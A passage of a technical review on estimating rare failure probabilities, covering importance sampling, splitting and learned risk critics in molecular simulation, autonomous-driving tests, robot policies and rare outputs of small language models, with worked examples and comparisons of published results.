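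Much of the recent progress has come from chemistry, where the committor is the probability that a molecule reaches one stable form before another. *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control* (Du, He and colleagues, 2026) steers a simulated molecule with an extra push proportional to the gradient of the logarithm of the estimated committor. This is the continuous counterpart of the zero-variance proposal. Because of the logarithm, the push depends on the ratio by which a move raises the probability, so it is as strong for a move that raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.01 as for one of the same length that raises it from 0.1 to 1.

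Because an estimate of zero would make the logarithm infinite, Du and colleagues have the network learn a compressed version of the committor that ranges from a small positive number ξ to 1 − ξ. They also cut trajectories short and use the current estimate at the endpoint, much as TD does, so training doesn't require complete transitions.

Their more successful training method stores each trajectory in a replay buffer along with the push that produced it. The training loss corrects for that push, so trajectories from earlier and worse proposals remain useful. In a simple system with two valleys, the average error in the committor, measured against a numerical solution, was 0.014 with replay and 0.160 for a version that used each trajectory once. An established method that learns from unsteered simulations had an error of 0.022.

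These are absolute errors, averaged over states whose probabilities range from 0 to 1. An average error of 0.014 is therefore little guide to the accuracy of the estimate for a state with a risk of 1 in 100,000. The reaction rates that Du and colleagues calculated for three two-dimensional landscapes are more relevant, and their relative errors were well below 1%. Those calculations also used the system's known long-run distribution, which an evaluator of a driving agent would not normally have.

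The method also worked on chignolin, a protein of ten amino acids, in a simulation with water that contained 6,468 atoms. Within 10 nanoseconds of simulated time, it was more accurate than the unsteered method was after 1,000 nanoseconds. Du and colleagues prove that training can settle only on the exact committor, but the proof assumes random noise in every direction. It doesn't cover their molecular simulations, where the noise acts only on momentum.

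He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pharos*, extend the approach to larger systems. On Trp-cage, a protein of 20 amino acids in a simulation of more than 10,000 atoms, steering reduced the simulation needed for an accurate committor by a factor of 17 to 36. The savings were smaller on the other systems. On alanine dipeptide, a 22-atom molecule, steered and unsteered learning needed similar amounts of simulation, although Du and colleagues had found a large advantage for steering on the same molecule. The benefit therefore depends on details of the set-up as well as on how rare the transition is.

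He and colleagues checked the learned committors by starting many unsteered simulations from each test configuration and counting where they ended. They also compared reaction rates to test whether the method estimates small numbers accurately. The rates at which paired ions separate in water span a factor of about 65 across six salts. The median error was within 10%, even for ions absent from the training data.

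He and colleagues calculated these rates with a staged method similar to splitting, using the learned committor as the level function. Errors in the network can then make the calculation less efficient without directly biasing the rate. An evaluator could use an inaccurate risk critic in the same way if the simulator can continue runs from intermediate states.

Researchers using the molecular methods know the simulator's forces and noise exactly and can add a push at every step, which evaluators of agents often cannot do. The methods still depend on training data that include the right routes. For a reaction between hydrogen cyanide molecules, He and colleagues took their training configurations from simulations that they had already forced towards the product. They describe adequate coverage as an open challenge and leave exploration strategies to later work.

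*Following the Committor Flow* (2025) addresses this problem with a loop designed to find several pathways at once. The loop recovered both routes on a standard landscape with three valleys. Weare and Dinner expect the best method to depend on whether a system has several pathways, and they call for a quantitative comparison of how quickly the adaptive methods converge.

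## Tests of trained agents in simulators

Nobody can solve the Bellman equation exactly for a neural network that drives a car through traffic, so the reference failure probabilities for trained agents usually come from counting failures in hundreds of thousands or millions of ordinary simulated runs.

### Learning from an agent's weaker versions

In an early demonstration in 2018, Uesato and colleagues evaluated two kinds of agent. One drove a simulated racing car round randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other had to keep a simulated humanoid standing from a random starting pose and failed if the humanoid's head dropped below 0.7 metres. The humanoid agents had trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, and the median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes.

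The evaluator could choose the start of each episode, meaning the track or the pose, but could neither see nor control the randomness that followed. A risk critic that identified dangerous starts would help, but training one on the finished agent would take far more than 300,000 episodes, because the critic needs many examples of falls. Uesato and colleagues avoided running new episodes by training their critic on records from the agent's own training, when earlier versions had failed more often. Their critic, which they call a failure probability predictor, takes as input the start, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions.

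The next step is to turn the critic into a proposal for choosing starts. Let f(x) be the probability of failure from start x, p(x) the ordinary probability of that start, and q(x) its probability under the proposal. A run from x fails with probability f(x) and then has weight p(x)/q(x), so the average squared result of a run is

Σ p(x)² f(x) / q(x), summed over all starts x.

This sum is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x). If nothing random happened after the start, f would always be 0 or 1, the square root would change nothing, and the formula would give the zero-variance proposal. Hidden randomness makes zero variance impossible because the same start can lead to failure in some runs but not others.

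The square root makes a large difference. If starts are instead sampled in proportion to p(x)f(x), the more obvious choice, the sum equals the overall failure probability multiplied by the share of starts that can fail at all. When every start carries some risk, this is the same variance as plain counting. Suppose 1% of starts have a failure probability of 1 in 100 and the rest have one of 1 in a million. Sampling in proportion to risk sends 99% of the runs to the dangerous starts, and the few failures from the other starts then have weights about 10,000 times as large as those from the dangerous starts. The square-root rule splits the runs about equally between the two groups and needs about 1/26 as many runs for the same precision.

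Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes each method needed for its estimate to fall within a factor of three of the true rate in 95% of attempts. In the driving task, their method needed 750 and counting needed 11,000. For the humanoid, their method needed 15,000 and counting needed 510,000, which is more than it took to train the agent. The standard is lenient, since counting needs only about five expected failures to meet it, compared with 100 for a relative error of 10%.

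Finding a single failure was much easier than estimating the probability of failure. For each attempt, the evaluator drew 10,000 poses and ran only the one that the critic rated most dangerous. The median humanoid agent fell after 33 attempts, about 3,100 times sooner than with random poses. The corresponding speedup for estimation was only 34-fold, because an estimate has to cover every important way of falling in the right proportion.

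The method also helped to choose among the 50 saved versions of the humanoid agent, 36 of which plain testing had failed to rank. The critic-guided estimates quickly eliminated the weak versions and led to a choice more than three times as reliable as the one from plain testing. Simply taking the last version would not have been safe, because reliability did not improve steadily during training. The researchers established this by running 160,000 ordinary episodes for each version, or 8 million in all, in which two versions never fell.

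### Whether the final agent fails in the same ways

The method assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to the failures of its earlier versions. In the ideal case, the failure probability is a product g(x)h, where g depends only on the start x and h only on the version of the agent. If an earlier version fails 100 times as often, it supplies 100 times as many failures from which to learn g. Even a large error in the critic's estimate of h does not affect the proposal, because h multiplies the risk of every start equally and cancels out.

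In a side experiment, Uesato and colleagues reran the exact starting conditions that had caused failures during training. The median humanoid agent fell after about 10,000 episodes, and one of the five agents never fell. In the driving task, fewer than 20 of the training tracks could occur in the test, and none of them made the final agents crash. The agents had evidently learned to handle many individual cases but remained weak in similar ones, so a critic that generalises is more useful than a list of old failures.

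The agreement with the reference values is better evidence. If the critic had rated an important kind of failure as safe, occasional failures with very large weights would have made the estimates erratic. But each final agent came from the same training run as the earlier versions used to train the critic, so the result may not hold for an agent that changes abruptly, for example by learning a faster gait that can make it fall in a new way.

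Suppose the final agent in the earlier example has acquired a new weakness, so that another 1% of starts now have a failure probability of 1 in 100, but the critic's estimate for those starts is still 1 in a million. The true risk has doubled to about 2 in 10,000. The proposal samples the newly dangerous starts only half as often as ordinary testing would, so a test of 10,000 runs has a 60% chance of containing no failure from them. In that case, the estimate is about 1 in 10,000, half the true risk, with an apparent relative error of 14%.

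Uesato and colleagues offer several safeguards. They point out that a critic trained on weaker agents usually overestimates the risk, but this is only a partial protection, because overestimating every start by the same factor leaves the proposal unchanged. For the humanoid, their critic compares each start with the 32 most similar ones in its data and raises its estimate if none is close. This doesn't help when a familiar start has become dangerous. The evaluator can also replace the square root with a smaller power of f, which spreads the runs more evenly, or run plain counting alongside the method and use the count if it includes at least several failures. Adding plain counting at most doubles the number of runs, but for a very rare failure the count will usually be zero.

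They accept that a critic with a blind spot will often make the estimate too low, but reply that plain testing on a realistic budget would probably find no failures at all. This is a good defence of the method for finding failures, but it is less convincing for measuring risk. When plain testing finds no failures, the result still gives a valid upper bound on the failure probability, whereas the error bar on a weighted estimate is misleading if the method has missed a kind of failure.

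They said they did not compare their method with the cross-entropy method or splitting because their only signal was whether the agent failed. But the humanoid simulator could have supplied a graded score, since a fall is defined by head height.

### Highway driving

Tests of driving systems usually have such a score. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, applied the cross-entropy method to two driving networks on a simulated 2-kilometre stretch of a Californian motorway, with five other cars. They used public recordings of real traffic to train the network that drove the other cars. The method could change 404 of that network's parameters, as well as the cars' starting positions, angles and speeds. The score was the shortest time to collision during a run, and a value below a chosen threshold counted as a dangerous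 event.

For the first network, which used laser range data, the method reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of 2 to 16, depending on the threshold. At the strictest threshold, 1.3 million ordinary runs gave a probability of 12.4 in a million, with a standard error of 3.1. The method's estimate from 100,000 runs was 19.8 in a million, with a standard error of 8.9, while the estimate from 100,000 ordinary runs was 20 in a million, with a standard error of 14.

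This comparison leaves out the 500,000 runs that the cross-entropy method used to learn its proposal. If the evaluator had used all 600,000 runs for counting, the standard error would have been about 4.5 in a million, half that of the cross-entropy method. For this network, then, the method would have been more efficient than counting only if the evaluator could reuse the proposal.

When the runs used to learn the proposal are included, the method compares better with counting for the second network, which drove from camera images and took about 15 times as long to simulate. Learning the proposal took 20,000 runs and the estimate took 50,000. At the strictest threshold, the variance was less than half of what counting would have achieved with all 70,000 runs. But the weighted estimates were lower than the ordinary ones at all four thresholds, by factors of 1.5 to 2.3, and there was no large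 reference run to show which were right. The gap could be due to chance or to a proposal that undersampled some kinds of danger.

The headline speed-up of up to 300 times per processor over road testing is the statistical gain multiplied by the simulator's speed relative to real driving.

Norden and colleagues used splitting to test OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system already installed in more than 4,500 cars. They again surrounded the car with five others on a motorway, varied the weather, and ran each simulation for at most 10 seconds. They counted a time to collision below 0.1 seconds as a failure, so the failure rate includes some very near misses. OpenPilot failed in about 1 simulation in 10,000, which they convert to one failure every 1,250 miles.

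For events with a probability below 1 in 1,000, splitting was more precise than counting with the same number of runs, and for the rarest events its variance was up to ten times lower. For more common events, counting was more precise. The researchers then fitted a model to the failures splitting had found and used it as the proposal distribution for importance sampling. This reduced the variance about 100-fold compared with counting, even when counting used as many runs as splitting and importance sampling combined.

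*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2024) estimated how often a simulated car would break each of four traffic rules during a four-second lane change. The rules covered safe distances, unnecessary braking, obstructing traffic and overtaking on the wrong side. The only randomness came from errors in the car's perception of other vehicles. The level function was the robustness of each rule. The program updated it at every time step, so splitting could copy a run from the moment it first crossed a level.

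| Rule | Reference (100,000 runs) | Splitting | Cross-entropy | Counting (250 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe distance | 0.0091 | 0.0088 | 0.000007 | 0.012 |
| Unnecessary braking | 0.0020 | 0.0015 | 8 × 10⁻²² | 0 |
| Obstructing traffic | 0.0036 | 0.0047 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0 |
| Overtaking | 0.000048 | 0.00035 | 0 | 0 |

The cross-entropy estimates were too low by a factor of at least 1,000. For the rule about obstructing traffic, the method generated more and more failures as it refitted its proposal distribution, yet its estimate kept falling. Innes and Ramamoorthy conclude that the method had concentrated on a small set of unlikely failures.

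Splitting was right on average for the first three rules, but individual estimates typically deviated by 68% to 105% of the reference value. The table also makes splitting look better against counting than it was. Splitting began with 250 runs but replaced 25 at every stage, which added roughly 1,100 to 1,500 partial runs for these rules. If counting had used as many complete runs, its relative error would have been between 28% and 54%. Counting would probably still have been more precise after adjusting for the shorter copied runs. This fits the OpenPilot result, in which splitting helped only for rarer events.

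For the rarest rule, the splitting estimate was about seven times too high. The printed spread is too large to be the standard deviation of five estimates with that average. Splitting was also sensitive to the number of runs it discarded at each stage. When it discarded too many or too few, all the surviving runs often ended up with the same score, and the algorithm could not continue.

### Training other drivers to cause crashes

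Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) achieved the largest reduction in testing, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained a neural network to control the traffic around the tested car. At each moment, the network sets the probability that the most threatening nearby vehicle makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in. When that vehicle isn't making such a manoeuvre, it follows a distribution learned from real traffic, as all the other vehicles do. Because the network changes few probabilities, most steps contribute a factor of 1 to the importance weight, which avoids much of the instability of long runs.

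Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a simpler version of this task, making the car crash as often as possible, because the few informative moments were lost among uneventful driving. The researchers therefore removed every state in which a crash was not realistically possible within about a second, and joined the remaining states together. In the basic motorway test, this discarded 96% of episodes and 99.8% of time steps. The reward for a crash was minus the product of two importance weights, one under the proposal being trained and the other under the policy that collected the data, so a higher reward meant a lower variance for the final estimate.

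The accuracy of the estimated crash rate depended on which policy collected the training data. When the network learned from runs under its own current proposal, crashes became more frequent during training, which looked like progress, but the final estimate was too low. When a separate, fixed policy collected the data, the estimate matched the reference.

In that test, the car crashed about once in 6.3 million ordinary 400-metre drives. Estimating this rate to within 30% at 90% confidence would take 190 million ordinary drives, but took 91,000 on average with the trained traffic. The trained traffic also reduced the number of drives needed about 2,000-fold on a busy roundabout and more than 900-fold on 25-kilometre trips. The same trained traffic gave a similar reduction for a second driving system that had played no part in its training. These figures exclude the simulations used to train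 the network.

Feng and colleagues then put a real car on two test tracks and fed virtual traffic into its software. The estimates reached the same 30% precision after 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million ordinary drives on each. The figure for ordinary drives was calculated rather than measured, so these estimates have no independent reference. Testing also stopped once the error calculated from the sample was small, which can happen before a rare failure with a large weight has occurred.

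### A walking robot in 2026

He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, used a similar approach on a simulation of Go2, a four-legged robot. The robot had to cross bumpy, hollowed ground, and each step drew one of 10,000 terrain shapes. A critic scored how likely each shape was to make the robot fail, and the proposal favoured the dangerous shapes while giving every shape some chance. From 119,990 weighted runs, the researchers estimated a failure rate of 3.58 in 10,000. After they retrained the robot on terrain the critic had scored as risky, the estimate fell to 1.47 in 10,000.

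Both numbers are importance-sampling estimates, and the researchers did not check them against a direct count of failures, although this would have been feasible. They ran about 120,000 weighted simulations for each version of the robot. At the estimated rate, the same number of ordinary runs would contain about 43 failures, which gives a relative error of 15%. The researchers did count failures directly for two tasks with a simulated robot arm, where several per cent of runs failed.

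The lack of a check matters because the same critic determined the training terrain, when the retrained policy took over from the original one, and the terrain for the final test. If the critic wrongly rated a type of terrain as safe, the robot would get little practice on that terrain and the test would seldom include it.

The same project tested a physical robot arm that had to place a banana on a plate. The estimated failure rate fell from 11.2% to 3.7%, based on 50 weighted trials. The weights were so uneven that the effective sample size was about 12, and the 95% interval for the improved system runs from 1.3% to 6.6%.

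### How accurate the reference values are

A reference value from counting has its own binomial error, which limits what agreement with it can prove. For the rarest event that each study checked in this way, the figures are roughly:

| Test | Failure probability | Ordinary runs | Relative error of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, driving | 1 in 2,000 | 5 million | at most 2.5% |
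| Uesato and colleagues, humanoid | 1 in 110,000 | 20 million | at most 10% |
| O'Kelly and colleagues | 1 in 81,000 | 1.3 million | 25% |
| Norden and colleagues | 1 in 10,000 | 160,000 | 25% |
| Innes and Ramamoorthy | 1 in 21,000 | 100,000 | 46% |
| Feng and colleagues | 1 in 6.3 million | 234 million | 16% |

In the last case, the reference sample contained about 37 crashes. That is probably too few to show whether the trained traffic missed a kind of crash responsible for a fifth of the risk. The comparison could have revealed an estimate that was wrong by a factor of two, the size of error that neglecting a major route causes in the jump example.

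Researchers can check these methods only against failures common enough to count, as all those in the table were, but evaluators most need the methods for rarer failures. For an agent whose failures are 1,000 times rarer, the evaluator has to assume that the method still covers the important routes to failure, and those routes may be different once training has removed the common ones.

### Errors that more runs do not reduce

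These methods reduce sampling error, but they do not correct errors in the simulator itself. Norden and colleagues say that no search algorithm can correct for unrealistic graphics or unrealistic models of human behaviour.

The assumed distribution of situations is particularly hard to get right, because behaviour that is rare on the road is also rare in the traffic recordings used to estimate its frequency. Suppose that half of the simulated crashes require another driver to do something that appears only four times in the recordings. The estimated frequency of that behaviour then has a relative error of about 50%, so the estimated crash rate is uncertain by about 25%, however many simulations the evaluator runs. If the behaviour never appears in the recordings, its estimated frequency depends entirely on how the model extrapolates.

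Simulators also leave out parts of real driving. Feng and colleagues listed six layers of a driving situation and modeled two, road layout and moving objects. Their test environment had no distribution for weather or temporary changes such as roadworks. Innes and Ramamoorthy fixed the traffic and the starting positions, and they generated perception errors from a statistical model of a real detector instead of running the detector. The simulated OpenPilot had no radar, which most cars with the system use, and no driver monitoring.

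OpenPilot's failure rate, estimated in simulation, is hard to compare with experience on the road. Drivers had covered more than 10 million miles with the system by then. One failure every 1,250 miles would mean about 8,000 failures, yet Norden and colleagues note a lack of publicly discussed incidents. The estimate may still be compatible with that lack of incidents, since real drivers can intervene, many of the simulated failures may have been near misses, and the test scenario may be harder than average driving. The simulation does not show how much each of these contributes.

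Testing on a track removes part of the uncertainty, because a real car's brakes, steering and control software replace simulated ones. But the surrounding traffic in the track tests was still virtual, and its assumed behaviour determined the weights.

An inaccurate simulator can still reveal real faults. In some of the OpenPilot crashes, low sun blinded the camera. The perception software correctly assigned high uncertainty to the position of the car ahead, but the planning software made poor use of that information and accelerated into the car. Engineers can fix this fault without knowing how often it occurs. They would need to trust the simulated weather, however, to decide whether to fix it before the crashes in heavy rain, which were twice as likely according to the fitted model.

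## Tests on language models

Tests of vehicles rely on an assumed distribution of traffic, but a language model provides its exact output distribution. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from the probabilities it assigns to every token in its vocabulary. This process is a Markov chain whose state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the evaluator can read off the probability of each step. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, so an evaluator who samples from an altered distribution can calculate each importance weight exactly.

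The difficulty is that a language model can generate so many different texts. GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷ different texts of only ten tokens. Texts that differ in one early token also never reach the same state, even if all their later tokens match. For runs from the same prompt, tabular TD would therefore have no advantage over Monte Carlo at any state. Pooling information between similar texts requires a neural network that treats them alike.

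### Rare prompts and rare answers

A failure can be rare because few prompts cause it or because the model rarely produces it in response to an ordinary prompt. Suppose one model can fail on only 1 prompt in 10,000, and fails on that prompt 1 time in 10, while another fails 1 time in 100,000 on every prompt. Both fail once in 100,000 queries, but the evaluator has to find the dangerous prompts for the first model and the dangerous answers for the second. Most tests isolate one source of rarity, either by keeping the prompt fixed and sampling answers, or by sampling prompts and always taking the model's most probable next token, which removes the randomness from the answer.

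*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced the problem of rare prompts in this form. Wu and Hilton used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight ways of generating random prompts, such as strings of Python code ending in a colon. The rare event was the model assigning the highest next-token probability to a chosen target token. For each model and type of prompt, they ran about 4.3 billion random prompts to get reference probabilities. They then chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000 and allowed each method about 65,000 runs, too few for counting to find most of the events even once.

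Two of the methods are importance samplers, which use the model's gradients to find prompt tokens that favour the target and then draw those tokens more often. A third, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), uses ordinary prompts instead of searching for failing ones. It records the model's activations on these prompts, which are the internal numbers from which the model calculates its token probabilities. It then splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real sets of activations into about 4 billion synthetic ones, and the estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the target. The method treats the two parts as independent, although uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

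The importance samplers outperformed QLD, which outperformed a constant guess. But many of the raw estimates were zero, where the error measure has no finite value, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each estimate with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other 255 tokens. An evaluator who already knew those probabilities would need the method much less, so the ranking is weak evidence of how the raw estimates would perform in practice.

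Wu and Hilton remained interested in methods like QLD because searching for a failing prompt can be hopeless even when the probability of failure is easy to estimate. For example, if a model's output were a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that gives a particular hash, but treating the output as random would give the right probability for that hash.

### How to score an estimate

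A score for estimates of small probabilities has to depend on the ratio between the estimate û and the true probability u. Squared log error, the square of log₁₀(û/u), penalises an estimate ten times too high as much as one ten times too low. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, u/û − ln(u/û) − 1, which penalises underestimates more. Both losses are infinite when the estimate is zero.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, designed a loss that stays finite:

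loss = u^(α−2) × ∫ (t − u) / (t + ε)^α dt, integrated from u to û.

The parameter α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate by the same factor. At α = 1.5 the two cost the same, and at α = 2 the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss if ε is zero. With ε negligibly small, the losses are:

| Estimate | Squared log error | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 1 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
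| 10 times too low | 1 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 100 times too high | 4 | 16 | 3.6 |
| 100 times too low | 4 | 16 | 94 |

With a small positive ε, an estimate of zero is scored almost as if it were ε. Parulekar and Liu set ε to 3.5 in a trillion in their comparison at α = 1.5. The penalty for an estimate of zero is then about 30 if the true probability is 1 in a billion, and about 3,400 if it is 1 in 100,000. The choice of ε therefore determines the size of this penalty, but the ranking of the methods they tested stayed the same when they varied ε over four orders of magnitude.

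They also wanted a proper scoring rule, under which an evaluator gets the best expected score by reporting an honest estimate. Suppose an evaluator thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million. The chance of failure on the next run is then about 5 in a million, and this is the best report under the Itakura–Saito loss. Under squared log error, the best report is 1 in a million. Parulekar and Liu's loss is lowest when the estimate equals the true probability, but the factor u^(α−2) changes the best report when the evaluator is uncertain. At α = 1.5, the best report is again 1 in a million.

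*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) repeats each estimate many times and reports the 95th percentile of the error in orders of magnitude, counting an estimate of zero as infinitely wrong. It avoids relative squared error because an underestimate can never be more than 100% too low, so a method that nearly always underestimates looks good until one of its rare, huge overestimates appears. In one of the paper's tests, the token with the worst estimates, which had a probability of about 1 in 10 billion, showed the largest improvement over counting in 95th-percentile error.

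By Yang and colleagues' score, counting is accurate to within a factor of ten once the chance of seeing no events falls to 5%, which takes about 3/u runs, where u is the probability of an event in each run. Counting needs almost the same number of runs to be accurate to within a factor of about three, so a lenient standard makes competing methods look better by comparison.

### Splitting on a model's activations

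Splitting is hard to apply to prompts because changing one token can change the answer completely. Parulekar and Liu instead applied it to the model's activations, which a program can change by small amounts. Their level function is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, and the event occurs when this margin reaches zero. At each stage, the program starts with 2,000 sets of activations, keeps the 40% with the largest margins, copies them to get back to 2,000, and makes 900 small random changes to each. Estimating a probability of 1 in a billion takes about 23 stages and roughly 40 million evaluations of the model's last layer.

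The random changes have to preserve the true distribution of activations, which nobody knows, so Parulekar and Liu used a heavy-tailed distribution fitted to about 65,000 ordinary examples. Their estimate is therefore the probability under the fitted distribution, and more computation will not remove the difference between that and the true probability. Some of the resulting activations may not correspond to any possible prompt.

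They compared the method with the earlier ones on Wu and Hilton's models and prompts, after correcting an error in the public QLD code that had made its results worse. Without the adjustment based on true probabilities, the importance samplers often gave estimates of zero for the rarest events because they found no failing prompt. QLD avoided zeros but overestimated, especially for the rarest events. The splitting estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied more.

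These differences explain why the ranking depends on the penalty. At α = 1.5, splitting had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and was about level with QLD on the two-layer model. At α = 2, QLD had a lower loss than splitting. The same reversal occurs between a method whose estimates are always ten times too high and one whose estimates are five times too high half the time and five times too low otherwise. The second method has the lower average loss at α = 1.5 (1.4 against 3.0), and the first has the lower average loss at α = 2 (1.4 against 1.6).

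An overestimate may be the safer error when deciding whether to release a model. But Parulekar and Liu's results don't make QLD a safe upper bound, because nothing guarantees that its two parts will depend on each other in a way that raises the estimate. Splitting sometimes produces severe underestimates, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to a poor fit in the tails of its fitted distribution. These underestimates can greatly increase its loss, which for prompts made of hexadecimal characters was 273 on the two-layer model at α = 1.5, compared with 66 for QLD.

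The reference values are also least certain for the rarest tokens. For a token with a probability of 1 in a billion, 4.3 billion prompts produce only about four events, so the reference has a relative error of 48%. This error is still small compared with the scatter of the estimates.

### Prompts that fail repeatedly

The cross-entropy method works on prompts if the evaluator can describe them with a few adjustable parts. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used nine templates for school mathematics problems, each with about 100,000 versions that differ in names and numbers. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b with little reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They counted a failure when the majority of several answers to the same problem was wrong or the vote was tied.

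The failures clustered on particular values. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. In one about sweetening drinks, 86% of Qwen's failures occurred when the ratio of sugar to water ended in 1, which led the model to convert cups to teaspoons unnecessarily. Kim and colleagues give each value of each adjustable part its own probability in the proposal distribution, refit these probabilities to the observed failures, and include 10% to 50% ordinary problems in the mix to limit the importance weights.

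The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini on one template with 16 answers per vote. With four answers per vote, the saving on the same template was only about 6%, because voting removes occasional errors and leaves those that a particular problem causes every time. On several other template-model pairs, the saving was less than twofold even with the largest votes. The method therefore suits models that repeatedly fail on a few problems, and helps little when failures are occasional and spread across all problems.

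The method can still distinguish models that look equally good on an ordinary test. On one template, the estimated failure rates were 0.0254% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.0328% for Gemini and 0.0614% for Qwen. The failure rates that Kim and colleagues quote range from about 2.6% down to 0.0254%. Even the lowest is about 25 times the 0.001% allowed by the "five nines" (99.999% reliability) in the paper's title.

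For the pairs with no failures, the reported upper bound on the failure rate is 0.00053%, which meets that standard. But this is the ordinary binomial bound for a million runs without a failure, at 99.5% confidence. With no failures to refit to, the cross-entropy method becomes plain counting. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, even the largest batch used, 100,000 problems, would contain only about one failure.

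### A model altered to fail more often

Yang and colleagues fix the prompt and study rare answers. Their proposal distribution is a copy of the model with slightly altered parameters, the numbers learned in training. Unlike a fixed adjustment to each token's probability, changing the parameters alters all the next-token probabilities together, in ways that depend on the text so far.

The altered model has to produce the event often without favouring only a few ways of producing it. Let r be the share of its texts that contain the event, and D the relative variance of the importance weights among those texts. The relative variance of one weighted text is then

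(1 − r + D) / r.

On the ladder with a step-up probability of 0.5, r is 1/32 and D is zero, which gives the value of 31 calculated earlier. In a language model, training that raises r can easily raise D much more, because it favors one easy phrase containing the event over the others.

Yang and colleagues call their training method iterative unalignment. For a target token, it repeats these steps 300 times:

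1. Draw 128 texts from the altered model.
2. Calculate the average log-probability of the target token at every position in each text, whether or not the token appears. This is the signal to increase.
3. Calculate how far the altered next-token probabilities have moved from the original ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence at each position. This is the penalty.
4. Change the parameters to increase the signal minus a multiple of the penalty.
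5. Raise the multiple if the effective sample size is below a target, and lower it if it is above.

The evaluator then stops training, draws fresh texts and calculates the usual weighted estimate. The signal in step 2 serves as a level function because it provides guidance before the event has ever occurred.

Penalising the variance of the weights directly would be less reliable, because a sample of 128 texts usually misses the largest weights. The divergence depends mainly on texts that the altered model writes often, so the same sample gives a good estimate of it. But Yang and colleagues say that the penalty can't recover event texts that the signal systematically misses.

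### Results down to one in a billion

Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most of the events required a particular token to appear somewhere in a text of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. Others required three tokens to appear, or a simple classifier to rate the text as profane.

Reference values can be unusually accurate when the event is the appearance of a single token. The researchers generated ordinary texts and, at each position until the token first appeared, added the model's probability of writing it next. On average, these sums exactly equal the probability of the event, and every text contributes to the estimate. With about a million texts, the relative error was 1.3% for the rarest event, which had a probability of 1.08 in a billion. Counting the texts that contain the token would require about 100 billion texts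 for a relative error of 10%. The reference method is better than the method under test for these events, but it relies on a structure that most failures lack.

The next table shows how many texts each method needed to be within a factor of ten in 95% of attempts. The first three rows are averages over ten events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million.

| Event | Counting | Altered model, after training | Saving including training |
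|---|---|---|---|
| One token in 10, GPT-2 Small | 87 million | 349 | 1,750-fold |
| One token in 50, GPT-2 Small | 92 million | 1,103 | 949-fold |
| One token in 10, Gemma-2 | 135 million | 1,445 | about 2,400-fold |
| Three tokens in a set order (1.3 in a million), GPT-2 Small | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |
| Three tokens in any order (3.7 in a million), GPT-2 Small | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11-fold |
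| Profane text (86 in a million), GPT-2 Small | 35,000 | 64 | none |

The savings for Gemma-2 and for profane text follow from the researchers' measured running times. For single tokens in this range on GPT-2 Small, the average saving stayed above 800-fold at every reported text length and accuracy level. Training on ten-token texts takes as long as generating about 46,000 ordinary ones, so counting is faster for any event more common than roughly 1 in 15,000. Three tokens in any order were harder than three in a set order because the altered model had to cover every possible order.

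Over 60 events on GPT-2 Small with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 10 million, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 15. Each estimate used only 128 texts after training. An error of this size is small enough to distinguish 1 in 10 million from 1 in a billion, but too large to measure either closely. The observed weights would imply a relative error of only about 50% if a third of the texts contained the event and the effective sample size among them was at its target of 10%. The actual error was larger, probably because most samples miss rare texts with large weights.

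Several familiar methods failed on the same kind of event. A weighted cross-entropy method, applied to the same adjustable parameters, produced two of the target tokens only once each in 64,000 texts. A method related to splitting, which copied the most promising partial texts, was slightly less efficient than counting because the copies soon all came from a few openings. A method that repeatedly rewrote the ends of texts found no events with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000. Yang and colleagues chose the settings for these comparisons, so the methods may work better with other settings.

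The results are the best evidence so far that importance sampling can estimate such small probabilities in a language model, but the events tested are far simpler than a dangerous failure. A model can delete important data with many different commands, and the evaluator would need a training signal that rises for all of them. The error grew when Yang and colleagues trained a proposal on one token and used it for events that also allowed or required other tokens.

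Yang and colleagues also tested only small models and short texts. They say this was because repeating the estimates often enough to measure their errors took about 25 million passes through the models. An agent that works for hours may write many thousands of tokens, and the importance weight contains a factor for each one. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, whereas Kim and colleagues' method needs only prompts and answers.

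Yang and colleagues cite a 2026 method by Angell and colleagues that estimates the probability of actual harmful answers by steering the model's activations. At probabilities around 1 in 10,000, it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simply counting harmful answers.

### Extrapolating to more queries

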